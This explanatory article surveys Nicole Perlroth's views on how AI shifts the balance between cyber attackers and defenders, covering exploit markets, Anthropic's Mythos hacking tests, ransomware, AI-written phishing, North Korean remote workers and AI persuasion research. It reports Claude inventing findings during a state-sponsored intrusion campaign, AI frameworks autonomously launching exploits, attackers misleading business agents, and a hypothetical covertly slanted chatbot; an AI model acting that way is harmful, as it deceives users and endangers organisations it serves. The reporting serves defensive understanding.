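# Nicole Perlroth on AI and the Balance Between Cyber Attackers and Defenders

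## Who is Nicole Perlroth, and what has she said about AI and hacking?

Nicole Perlroth is an author and investor who covered cybersecurity for The New York Times for a decade. Since 2023 she has spoken regularly about how artificial intelligence affects hacking. She thinks AI gives ordinary criminals abilities that only intelligence agencies and elite hackers used to have, and that attackers held the advantage as of March 2026. She also thinks better tools and more careful software development can still change the outcome.

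Security researchers discuss this question in terms of the offense-defense balance, which is how hard and expensive it is to attack computer systems successfully compared with defending them. AI could make every attacker more capable without changing the balance if it helped defenders just as much.

### How a flaw becomes an attack

Suppose a small firm sells a program that medical clinics use to book appointments. Patients can upload a photo of their insurance card. The program checks that the file is named like an image but doesn't check its contents, so anyone can upload code under an image's name, and the clinic's server will run it. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. As long as the firm doesn't know about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day because the firm has had zero days to repair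 it.

A hacker who notices the flaw still has to write code that gets through the upload form and gives her control of the server. That code is an exploit, which turns a vulnerability into access or damage. She sells it to a broker, the broker sells it to a criminal gang, and the gang copies the patient records of forty clinics. Some weeks later, a technician at one clinic notices odd traffic, traces it to the upload form and tells the firm. The firm releases a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Clinics that install it are safe from this exploit, but those that delay are in some ways worse off than before, because other hackers can now compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

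Somebody could also have attacked the clinic through its login page, the receptionist's email account, the laptop a doctor takes home or the outside company that maintains the phones. Together with the upload form, these make up the clinic's attack surface, and each new program or supplier adds to it.

Attackers have long had an advantage in cybersecurity because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to cover them all. If a clinic has 100 possible ways in, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being open on a given day, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Making each one ten times safer still leaves a chance of almost 10 percent. Real break-ins are less one-sided, since an intruder who gets in still has to find the records and copy them without setting off an alarm, and one alarm may be enough for the defender to stop them.

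The sale in the example is realistic too. In an early 2022 talk, transcribed in full in UVA Law's *Cybersecurity Beyond the Headlines*, Perlroth described the going rates for an exploit that takes over a phone remotely. Brokers, some of them in Washington and Virginia, offered $2.5 million for one that worked on iPhones and $3 million for one that worked on Android. Companies in the Gulf offered $3.5 million. The seller had to keep quiet forever, because once Apple learns of the flaw, it writes a patch and the buyer's investment is worth nothing. She said the brokers' biggest customers were government agencies.

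### What she took from reporting

Perlroth's reporting left her with two convictions that run through her later remarks on AI.

One of Perlroth's points is that companies are largely on their own. Early in her time on the beat, hackers broke into The New York Times itself, and she sat with the paper's security team as it responded. According to Cool's (2021) profile for Stanford's business school, the paper identified the intruders as a Beijing-based group backed by the Chinese government. FBI agents came, ostensibly to collect evidence, and then closed their binders. Perlroth remembers this as when she realized no one was going to go after the attackers.

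Perlroth also argues that advanced hacking tools do not stay with the agencies that make or buy them, which is the subject of her 2021 book on the zero-day market, *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*. Americans, Russians and Iranians all use the same phones, Windows and industrial control software, so when the US government keeps a zero-day flaw secret to spy with it, it leaves its own citizens exposed to the same flaw. She told the UVA Law audience that the government has a process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the maker. Officials weigh how hard the flaw was to find, how widely people use the software and how much damage an enemy could do with it.

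Her main example of that process going wrong is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft systems. It belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a series of the agency's exploits, including EternalBlue. North Korea used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that locked hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide. Russia then used it against Ukraine in NotPetya, an attack that spread far beyond that country and that Perlroth called the costliest the world had seen.

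By 2022 she had also noticed that criminals no longer needed much skill. Ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, had begun to rent out their code, negotiation platforms and leak sites for a share of the proceeds. Months before ChatGPT was released, she told the same audience that the barrier to entry "has gotten to be so low." Her later claim that AI spreads elite abilities to ordinary attackers extends an argument she was already making about leaks, brokers and rented tools. Her position is consistent, but that is also a reason for some caution, since people can scrutinize a new technology less than they should when it seems to fit an old story so well.

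She also sat on the advisory committee of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves. She no longer held that role by July 2025, according to Black Hat (2025), the organizer of a large annual security conference.

### Her financial interests

Perlroth now makes her living largely from the security industry, which she used to cover. She founded and runs Silver Buckshot Ventures, which invests in young security companies. In a podcast description on Chartable, she calls it a "mission fund" whose companies are together meant to take away every tool an attacker has. She is also a venture partner at Ballistic Ventures, a larger firm that invests only in security. When Ballistic Ventures announced her appointment, it said she had personally advised and invested in more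 than a dozen security start-ups. DTEX, another security company, has a profile of her on its website, titled *Nicole Perlroth*.

Perlroth's podcast *To Catch a Thief* (2025) tells the history of Chinese state hacking through interviews with victims and officials. Much of it is journalism, but the producer and copyright holder is Rubrik, a company that sells data security and recovery from attacks. Rubrik gave Perlroth the title "Chief Cyber Raconteur", and its chief executive, Bipul Sinha, was one of the guests in the final episode of the first season.

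These interests may overlap with the companies she recommends. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The New Cyber Arms Race in the Age of AI*, she praised Semgrep in a talk at Stanford in March 2026. Semgrep's software checks code for security problems as programmers write it. In the same talk, she described the work of Alethea and Blackbird, which detect disinformation campaigns. Later that month, she gave a joint video interview at the RSAC security conference with Evan Pena, a founder of the start-up Armadin.

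Two of the four, Alethea and Armadin, are holdings. Cybercrime Magazine's *This Is How They Tell Me The World Ends* (2026) lists both among Silver Buckshot's investments as of April 2026, and F4 Fund lists both in Ballistic's portfolio. Ballistic's tie to Armadin is especially close. It led the seed part of a funding round that brought the start-up about $190 million in March 2026, and Armadin's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, is a partner at Ballistic. Semgrep and Blackbird do not appear on the Silver Buckshot list. It is unconfirmed whether Ballistic holds a stake in either, or whether Perlroth has invested her own money.

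Perlroth's comments about Alethea and Armadin are an investor's opinions of her own investments. Readers could easily miss this, because Stanford's summary mentions that she launched a venture firm but not that Alethea is one of its companies. Her praise of Semgrep is less of a concern, though she also invests personally, so her fund's list of investments can't rule out a stake in the company.

Her general claim that attackers are ahead is harder to discount in this way, because almost any company that sells protection does better when customers are worried. Ballistic also has reason to want investors to think security is a growing market. It was seeking $490 million for two new funds in November 2026, according to Venture Capital Archive's *Ballistic Ventures*. But she was giving much the same warning in early 2022, when her host at the University of Virginia introduced her as a reporter,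 author and lecturer. So the investments probably did not create the view, although they do give her a financial incentive to repeat it.

They also affect how much weight to give people who agree with her. As Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Mandia and two other security veterans warned in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Mandia knows the field very well, but he and Perlroth have a stake in the same company, so his agreement with her should not count as independent support.

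### The record since 2023

Her statements on AI begin with a panel at Verify, a conference for journalists and policy experts, in April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released the panel on its podcast. Lawfare's editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, moderated. The other speakers were Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI.

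The panel covered three dangers that people still tend to confuse: threats to AI systems, such as tampering with the data a model learns from; harm that a model does without being asked to; and people's misuse of language models, for instance to write convincing scam emails. Lawfare's description doesn't attribute a particular position to any of the four participants, so it shows what Perlroth was discussing in 2023 but not what she concluded. Since then, she has most often discussed misuse by people.

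The records of her later statements vary widely in quality, and their dates need care. The final episode of the podcast's first season came out on 29 May 2025, but she recorded it earlier, in front of an audience at the New York Stock Exchange. Rubrik described the event in the week after the series began, and the fifth episode came out on 7 April, so her remarks in the finale are at least several weeks older than its release date.

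The second of her two interviews with the technology journalist Kara Swisher, *The Cyberattack We’re Not Ready For* (On with Kara Swisher), is listed without a date but must come from June or July 2026. Its description refers to the second season of Perlroth's podcast, about North Koreans who take remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. That season opened on 9 June with *Strange Things Are Happening* (Perlroth, 2026), and the interview's listing was online by 18 July.

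| Date | Occasion | Subject | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Panel for the Lawfare podcast | Threats to AI, from AI and from its misuse | Recording, short description |
| March 2025 | First interview with Kara Swisher | Cyber threats, including AI | Recording |
| 29 May 2025 | Season one finale, hosted by Perlroth | Chinese hackers inside US infrastructure | Recording, blurb |
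| 7 August 2025 | Keynote at Black Hat | Quieter, more autonomous attacks | Organizer's advance summary |
| 3 March 2026 | Talk at Stanford Graduate School of Business | Attackers' current advantage | Recording, organizer's summary with quotations |
| 4 May 2026 | Interview with Nicholas Carlini, hosted by Perlroth | Anthropic's Mythos model and a surge of zero-days | Recording, blurb |
| June or July 2026 | Second interview, On with Kara Swisher | A possible wave of simultaneous attacks | Recording, blurb |

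The differences in the last column affect how much readers can attribute to her. The Stanford organizers paraphrased her best-known judgment, that hackers currently have the advantage, although the sentences around it include many of her own words. The text for the Black Hat keynote is weaker evidence because the conference published it as advertising on 10 July 2025, four weeks before she spoke.

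Podcast blurbs are also hard to attribute, because they mix the host's questions with the guest's answers. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave the model only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. The blurb for his conversation with Perlroth ends with the question of whether defenders can regain the advantage in a world where almost anything can be hacked, given enough computing power. That view of the world may be his assessment, her framing of it, or a copywriter's summary, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her position.

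## How does she say AI changes the finding and use of software flaws?

Perlroth used to report on the market for software flaws. In a March 2026 talk, which Stanford Graduate School of Business wrote up, she said that a company might take years to discover a zero-day in its own product. "The highest bidder right now is the Saudis," she said, and they would pay $10 million for a really good iPhone exploit. Few people can find such flaws and few buyers can pay that much, so the best exploits have mostly stayed with governments and their suppliers. But she said AI tools are starting to find weaknesses far faster than people can. If finding flaws becomes cheap, criminals and smaller states can mount attacks that used to take an elite intelligence agency.

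Each step could be true without the next. A thief who finds a flaw still has to turn it into an exploit and use it on someone who hasn't installed the patch and won't notice the intrusion in time.

### Are good exploits still scarce?

Details of private sales are rarely made public, so her $10 million figure is hard to check. Apple pays much less to researchers who report flaws to it, with a top reward of $2 million before bonuses for an attack that needs no click from the victim, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). A gap of that size is plausible, because a spy agency pays to keep using a flaw that Apple would fix.

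The price increase is harder to reconcile with her argument. In early 2022 she put the Gulf offer for a phone exploit at $3.5 million, and by her own figures the price had nearly tripled by 2026. If AI had already made iPhone exploits plentiful by then, the price should have been falling. It probably rose partly because phones have become harder to break into. Apple, for instance, added a new memory defense to the iPhone 17.

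Another part may be that AI had sped up only half of the job. "Bugs are not exploits," says iVerify, a phone security company, which argues that AI has made flaws easier to find but that turning one into a working iPhone exploit still takes techniques that their owners keep private. Mark Dowd, who directs the offensive research firm Vigilant Labs, also seems to have been less alarmed than much of the industry, judging by the description of his April 2026 interview, Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026). He has a stake in the answer too, because AI might undercut his business.

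For browsers, this barrier had weakened by October 2026. The security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an exploit for Google's Chrome browser in six days, combining three flaws to run code on a Windows computer. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) valued the exploit at $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws. Specialists like XBOW's staff evidently no longer need a restricted model for this kind of work, though this doesn't mean that anyone could have done it.

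Exploits can also stop being scarce without AI. According to iVerify, attackers used two leaked sets of iPhone exploits, Coruna and DarkSword, against large numbers of people in 2026. That fits Perlroth's older argument, that such tools get out of their owners' control, better than it fits her newer one.

### What Anthropic's tests found

The most detailed evidence that software flaws have become cheap to find comes from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in roughly a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and reported either nothing or a flaw with a demonstration.

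They ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then screened out trivial reports. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

The oldest flaw they found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a server.

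Earlier models could find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous model, a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Firefox had already patched these flaws, and the exploits worked against the engine, which is only one part of the browser.

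In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each run caused. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, which means full control over what the program does next, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never reached it.

Two results are relevant to Perlroth's claim that elite abilities are spreading. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and succeeded in more than half of its attempts to exploit them. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Because such flaws are already public, people who haven't installed the patch are protected mainly by the time an attacker needs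 to write an exploit.

The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defense. It also couldn't produce a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. Nobody was watching for intruders in these tests, which measured how well the model finds flaws and writes exploits. Those skills are only part of what it takes to steal from a company.

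Software makers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws when Anthropic published the results, so outsiders couldn't check most of them. The researchers published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic had those reports in April.

Models other than Mythos Preview could also do some of this. Niels Provos recalled in *The day after the zero-days* (2026) that he wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. The discovery of the flaw made him wonder whether a cleverly organized search with weaker models could do as well. He went on to find zero-days with older models, according to Wilson in *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models*. So withholding one model probably slows the spread of these abilities less than it might seem to.

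### Her interview with Nicholas Carlini

Perlroth interviewed Nicholas Carlini, the first author of Anthropic's report, in May 2026. In the producers' summary of the interview, Carlini says that the AI model Mythos can find and exploit flaws in some of the world's most hardened software with minimal human input, and that it has already hacked most of the operating systems in use. Anthropic's report describes tests on the company's own copies of the software, so "hacked" here does not mean that anyone broke into other people's computers.

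Perlroth pressed him on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back and on reports that unauthorized people might already have used it. She also asked whether state hackers would target researchers with early access. These questions follow naturally from her reporting on the NSA's loss of EternalBlue.

The producers didn't summarize his replies, but Carlini and colleagues had explained the decision in April. They wanted to give defenders of the most important software a head start before similar models became widely available. They expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, after a difficult transition.

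The two also discussed whether AI will overwhelm bug bounty programs, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, several programs had already shut down or banned AI-written reports, and sorting through such reports took so long that it might soon delay patches. If so, making flaws easier to find can leave people exposed for longer, even when the finder is trying to help.

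Rubrik, which sells recovery products, calls resilience and recovery "the only strategy left" in its promotional text for the interview, *North Korea Didn't Invade. It Logged In*. Carlini's report instead recommends that defenders find flaws early and patch faster, and Perlroth's advice at Stanford was mostly about checking code and suppliers.

### Ransomware and human error

Once a ransomware gang gets into a network, it has to look around, find the data the victim most needs, lock it, and negotiate a payment. Perlroth said at Stanford that AI is automating much of this work, from choosing the data to negotiating through chatbots.

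Attackers could lock files automatically long before language models existed, so AI probably adds most in the stages that used to need judgment or conversation. That would make smaller victims worth attacking. A gang with one negotiator goes after a few large companies, but with a chatbot it can also extort small businesses such as dentists' offices.

There is some evidence that the skill required has fallen as well. A speaker on CyberWire's *AI Security Brief 7.2.26* (2026) described people who sell functioning ransomware even though they can't code and don't understand how it works. When it breaks, they ask an AI how to fix it. This is one speaker's account, with no figure for how common such sellers are.

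In her Stanford talk, Perlroth said that with AI "there's no more room for human error" in familiar precautions, such as looking for vulnerabilities and using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Her reason is that attackers can use AI to find and exploit lapses at scale.

A simple calculation illustrates what she may mean. Suppose a technician leaves an account unprotected for ten days, and attackers check any given account at random times, once a year on average. The chance that they find the mistake within those ten days is 1 − e^(−10/365), or just under 3 percent. If they check every five days on average, the chance that they find the same mistake is 1 − e^(−10/5), or about 86 percent.

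Taken literally, though, the line is too strong. Finding one mistake is often not enough, as the failed attempts on Linux suggest, and a well-designed system tolerates some human mistakes. She also said that attackers can now exploit flaws "in sub-seconds in some cases." That is believable for running an existing exploit, but writing a new one took hours or longer in Anthropic's tests.

### How AI adds new flaws

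Perlroth thinks AI also gives attackers more flaws to find. She told founders that "every time you introduce new code, you're widening an attack surface." She was talking about vibe-coding, in which people have a model write a program and often use the result without reading it closely.

The Stanford organizers supported this with a study in which AI-written code "received failing grades" for security. They didn't name the study or say that Perlroth had cited it. It may be the 2025 *GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools. Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. It chose tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, so the figure doesn't measure how much of all AI-written code is unsafe. The figure also dates from 2025 and means little without a failure rate for human programmers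 on the same tasks.

Her point holds even if AI writes safer code than people do, because there will be so much more of it. If a company's code triples while flaws per line halve, the company ends up with 50 percent more flaws. Complexity makes this worse, since flaws also arise where programs connect. Going from ten programs to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

AI agents that run parts of a business raise a related problem. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the company's email and bank account, and an attacker who misleads it may be able to use that access without exploiting a software flaw. At Stanford, Perlroth praised security agents that check a company's suppliers around the clock, but these agents also need access, so they add to the company's attack surface.

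### Her fear of simultaneous attacks on infrastructure

Perlroth says on Rubrik's podcast page that she travels the world educating people about the potential for "a cataclysmic, cascading cyberattack." The reporting behind this fear is mostly about China. In the first season of her podcast, the FBI calls the general manager of an electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Chinese hackers were inside his systems and those of hundreds of other power, water and pipeline operators. They took hardly any data, and the targets had little value to spies, so sabotage seems the most likely purpose.

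These hackers did not need AI to get in. In May 2025, however, Perlroth argued that AI could do at scale what hackers do by hand. The Stanford organizers later wrote of destructive attacks hitting many organizations "simultaneously." That word is theirs, but Perlroth discussed the same danger in her second interview with Kara Swisher. Timing matters because a water utility that goes down alone can borrow crews and equipment from its neighbors, but may have nobody to borrow from if forty utilities go down on the same morning.

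There is better evidence for the intrusions than for the difference AI would make. China apparently reached hundreds of operators with human hackers, so a shortage of labor probably isn't what has stopped it from doing damage. Fear of retaliation is a likelier reason, and AI doesn't remove that fear. Her argument is stronger for groups that have less to lose and until now lacked the skill, although they would still need to understand the equipment at each plant.

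Others have since voiced similar fears. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *The Hackening* that many participants at a small conference in October 2026 predicted the internet would become severely hostile within six to twelve months, and that several urged people to prepare for power and water outages.

### Has cheaper discovery led to more break-ins?

Finding more flaws doesn't have to lead to more break-ins. Suppose attackers find 10 new flaws a year, turn half of them into exploits, and break into 20 organizations with each exploit before patches stop them. That makes 100 break-ins. If AI lets them find 50 flaws and they still turn half into exploits, but faster patching cuts the victims of each exploit to 4, the total is still 100. The number of break-ins therefore depends on how quickly people repair their systems as well as on how quickly attackers find flaws. Mozilla, for instance, used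 Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and has fixed them, according to Schneier on Security.

Google's yearly counts of zero-days that attackers used show no surge through 2025. The company counted about 100 in 2023, between 75 and 78 in 2024, and 90 in 2025. These totals leave out attacks that nobody detected, and they don't cover the period since Mythos Preview appeared.

They also miss attacks that don't use zero-days. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to target about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. The group got into only a small number of the targets and relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and Claude sometimes invented findings. The case supports Perlroth's claims about automation more than her claims about zero-days.

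Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026) reported that Google disclosed the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit in May 2026. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool. DX Today's podcast *Google Catches the First AI Built Zero Day* (2026) described it as a mass attack that almost happened. The case confirms that criminals can now use AI to develop such exploits, but the planned attack did not go ahead.

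The largest test so far came in October 2026, which some experts called "Black October," according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Researchers using an OpenAI model had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The maintainers planned to release the patch before anyone announced the flaws, but word got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, whose team shipped the fix ahead of schedule, said they had already heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP and had found the flaw themselves that night.

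By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation, though many people had expected attackers to move just as fast. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that governments and companies had rushed to fix the month's flaws. That emergency response may partly explain the lack of reported mass exploitation, but defenders can't repeat it every week.

In November Google reported real attacks in which an AI framework wrote and launched exploits with no human involved (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, added that both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly adopting such tools. The framework targeted flaws that already had patches, so its victims had not yet installed them, and none of its attacks would count as zero-days.

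## How does she think AI changes phishing, impersonation and influence operations?

Attackers don't need a software flaw if they can trick an employee into giving them a password. Gaining access by deceiving people is called social engineering. Its most common form is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or a supplier.

Perlroth thinks AI already makes these attacks more effective. In its summary of her March 2026 talk, Stanford Graduate School of Business mentions more convincing phishing emails and deepfakes (false audio or video made with AI), which attackers use to impersonate executives and trusted contacts. The wording is the organizers', but it fits what she said at Black Hat in August 2025.

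### Why tailored messages used to be rare

Until recently, scammers had to choose between quantity and quality. Mass emails cost almost nothing to send, but many had bad grammar or an implausible story. Tailored messages worked better but took much more labor. As *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) explains, the attacker had to research the target, know their native language and understand the computer systems they used.

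If a phishing message takes an hour of work worth $30, and one target in fifty falls for it, each success costs $1,500, so the attacker will only bother with people who have access to a lot of money. If a language model does the same work for ten cents, each success costs $5, and almost anyone with a bank account is worth targeting, even if the messages are no better than handmade ones.

There is some experimental evidence that AI can do this work. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers built a tool that looked up each target online, wrote a personalized email and sent it. They tested it on 101 recruited participants split among four groups. The AI's emails got 54 percent of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts. Generic phishing emails got 12 percent. When a person helped the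 AI, the rate was 56 percent, but the groups were far too small to show whether the help made a difference.

In the trial, AI-written phishing emails were more effective than mass emails but no more effective than those written by a skilled human. This result supports Perlroth's claim mainly because skilled humans are expensive. The models tested are two years old, and current ones probably do at least as well.

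Some newer research measures how suspicious phishing emails look, which is easier than measuring clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites the ethical problems of testing such emails on the people they target. In the study, one group instead rated how suspicious AI-written phishing emails looked, and another group rated real phishing emails from an industry database. People rating emails in a study probably read more carefully than people going through their inbox.

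### Deepfakes and pressure on victims

In November 2026, the FBI said that North Korean hackers had used fake video calls to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). The hackers sent invitations from accounts they had stolen from earlier victims. When a target joined the call, the hackers played a video of someone the target knew, and after a few seconds claimed that they couldn't hear the target. They then offered a link to fix the problem, which installed malware.

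Much of that video was genuine. The hackers secretly recorded each victim's webcam and played the recording to the next victim. They also made deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, which the Justice Department said made the scheme even more effective. Since real footage was often enough to fool victims, it is hard to tell how much the hackers would have stolen without AI.

Perlroth also said in her Black Hat talk that some ransomware groups train chatbots to put maximum pressure on victims during negotiations, according to Gonzales (2025) in *Former New York Times Cyber Reporter Issues Chilling Warning at Black Hat*. Gonzales paraphrased the remark and named no groups. Skillful wording probably matters less in these negotiations than in phishing, because a gang's leverage comes mostly from the files it has locked or stolen.

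### North Korean remote workers

Perlroth's longest work on deception is the 2026 season of her podcast, which covers North Koreans who get remote jobs at American companies. "We are witnessing a complete subversion of trust," she said in Rubrik's launch announcement (2026).

A worker, often living in China or Russia, applies for programming jobs under an identity he has stolen or bought. The company that hires him mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. To the employer, he seems to be logging in from Florida. A house or closet full of these machines is called a laptop farm. The pay goes to North Korea, where the regime keeps an estimated 90 percent, according to Rubrik's *The Dream Hire* (2026). The US Treasury estimates that the scheme brought in $800 million in 2024.

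Nisos, a private investigations firm, has provided the most detailed view of how a group of these workers operates. A man calling himself Joseph applied for a job there in June 2025, and in his interview he seemed to be reading his answers off the screen. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the interviewers asked how a made-up hurricane had affected his home in Florida, and he calmly described some wind and rain.

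Nisos hired Joseph anyway and sent him a laptop rigged for surveillance. Its camera showed a closet full of other companies' computers. According to Rubrik's *The Cell* (2026), he then logged into his personal Google account on the laptop, and the passwords he had stored there led investigators to the Discord server where his 22-person cell coordinated its work.

The cell sent more than 170,000 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 offers, according to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*. That is about one offer for every 2,200 applications, and about 25 applications a day for each worker. Nisos gives the success rate per application as 0.35 percent, but its totals imply about 0.04 percent. The 0.35 percent figure matches the share of interviews that led to an offer.

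Workers used a transparent overlay that put ChatGPT's answers on the screen during video interviews, so they could read them while looking at the interviewer. One false persona had an AI-generated headshot and biography. AI probably also made it practical to adapt so many résumés to so many job advertisements.

Deepfakes seem to matter less than the show's marketing suggests. Rubrik advertises the season with a line about "deepfake operations" that get agents into Fortune 500 companies, but its more detailed accounts mostly describe simpler tricks, such as workers turning their cameras off, sitting with a bright light behind them, or paying an American to attend the interview.

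A joint government alert from July 2026, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, gives a similar impression. Published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, it deals mostly with forged documents, hired stand-ins and laptop farms, and mentions artificially generated video only briefly, as one of many warning signs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more worried about deepfakes and thinks the flaws that still give them away are disappearing fast.

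AI plays a small part in the scheme. The scheme is about ten years old, and the FBI was warning companies about it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The workers would probably get fewer interviews without AI, but they could carry on. Most of them do need Americans to receive the laptops.

Perlroth went to Cincinnati to meet one of these helpers, a 21-year-old named Lexi. Rubrik's *The Facilitators* (2026) describes how a recruiter found her on Reddit, spent weeks befriending her and offered her $100 a month to keep a laptop running at her home. She hosted laptops for months without knowing that North Koreans were using them. Another helper, Christina Chapman, ran 90 machines in Arizona. The operation generated $17.5 million, of which she made less than $160,000. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

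This dependence on people and addresses lets the authorities seize equipment. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices. Employers can also look for physical clues. Amazon noticed that keystrokes from one worker arrived about ten times more slowly than expected because they came from the other side of the world. It fed signals like this into AI models, which flagged 1,800 attempts by North Koreans to get hired.

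The podcast seems to treat AI mainly as a future danger. The description of the last episode includes the question of what will happen when AI gives these workers "autonomous exploitation," the ability to find and use software flaws without expert help. This worry is reasonable because someone on the payroll is already past many of the defenses that stop an outsider.

### Disinformation and the people who can't buy protection

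According to the organizers' paraphrase, Perlroth said at Stanford that she considers disinformation the most immediate and destabilizing threat, even though she follows hacking closely. She thinks so because AI makes influence operations much cheaper and more effective. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to change what people believe or to discredit a target. Running a thousand fake accounts that could hold a conversation used to take an office full of staff, but language models can now write most of the messages.

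Some companies, including Alethea, in which Perlroth has a financial interest, detect these campaigns, trace where they come from and ask platforms to remove harmful posts. She said such services are mostly available to large corporations and well-funded institutions. "I worry about the rest of us," she said, and asked what people would do if they wrote a book that someone didn't like. She thought the tools could become a form of censorship, with "very powerful silencing capabilities."

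Suppose a local reporter writes about a property developer, and the next week hundreds of social media accounts accuse the reporter of taking bribes. A large company could pay specialists to show that the accounts are connected, but she has to deal with them herself. Even if hardly anyone believes the accusation, she may decide that the next story isn't worth the trouble.

Perlroth had long been thinking about silencing. At Black Hat she cited North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the hack of the Democratic National Committee, and spoke of "an assault on the First Amendment." Neither attack needed modern AI. An episode of her podcast presents the Sony attack as a model for using stolen data as psychological warfare.

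Her ranking is hard to check because it compares very different kinds of harm. Investigators can add up stolen cryptocurrency, but nobody has a good count of the articles that people were too frightened to write. Experiments can still test one part of her reasoning, which is whether AI is good at changing minds.

### How persuasive is AI?

In open conversation, AI is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to research in advance and could win cash prizes.

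The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, while the AI moved it by almost 13. Hackenburg and colleagues later let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the debaters still lost. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

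The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An influence operation that posts short comments under news stories would lose much of this advantage.

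In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Personalization may matter less in politics than in phishing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a larger one that found only small effects and concluded that facts mattered more.

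Some covert campaigns couldn't use long, openly argued conversations like the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested. For example, if someone secretly slanted a chatbot that people use every day so that it argued against their views on a certain topic, it would have to argue briefly or only occasionally to avoid notice, and would probably persuade less as a result.

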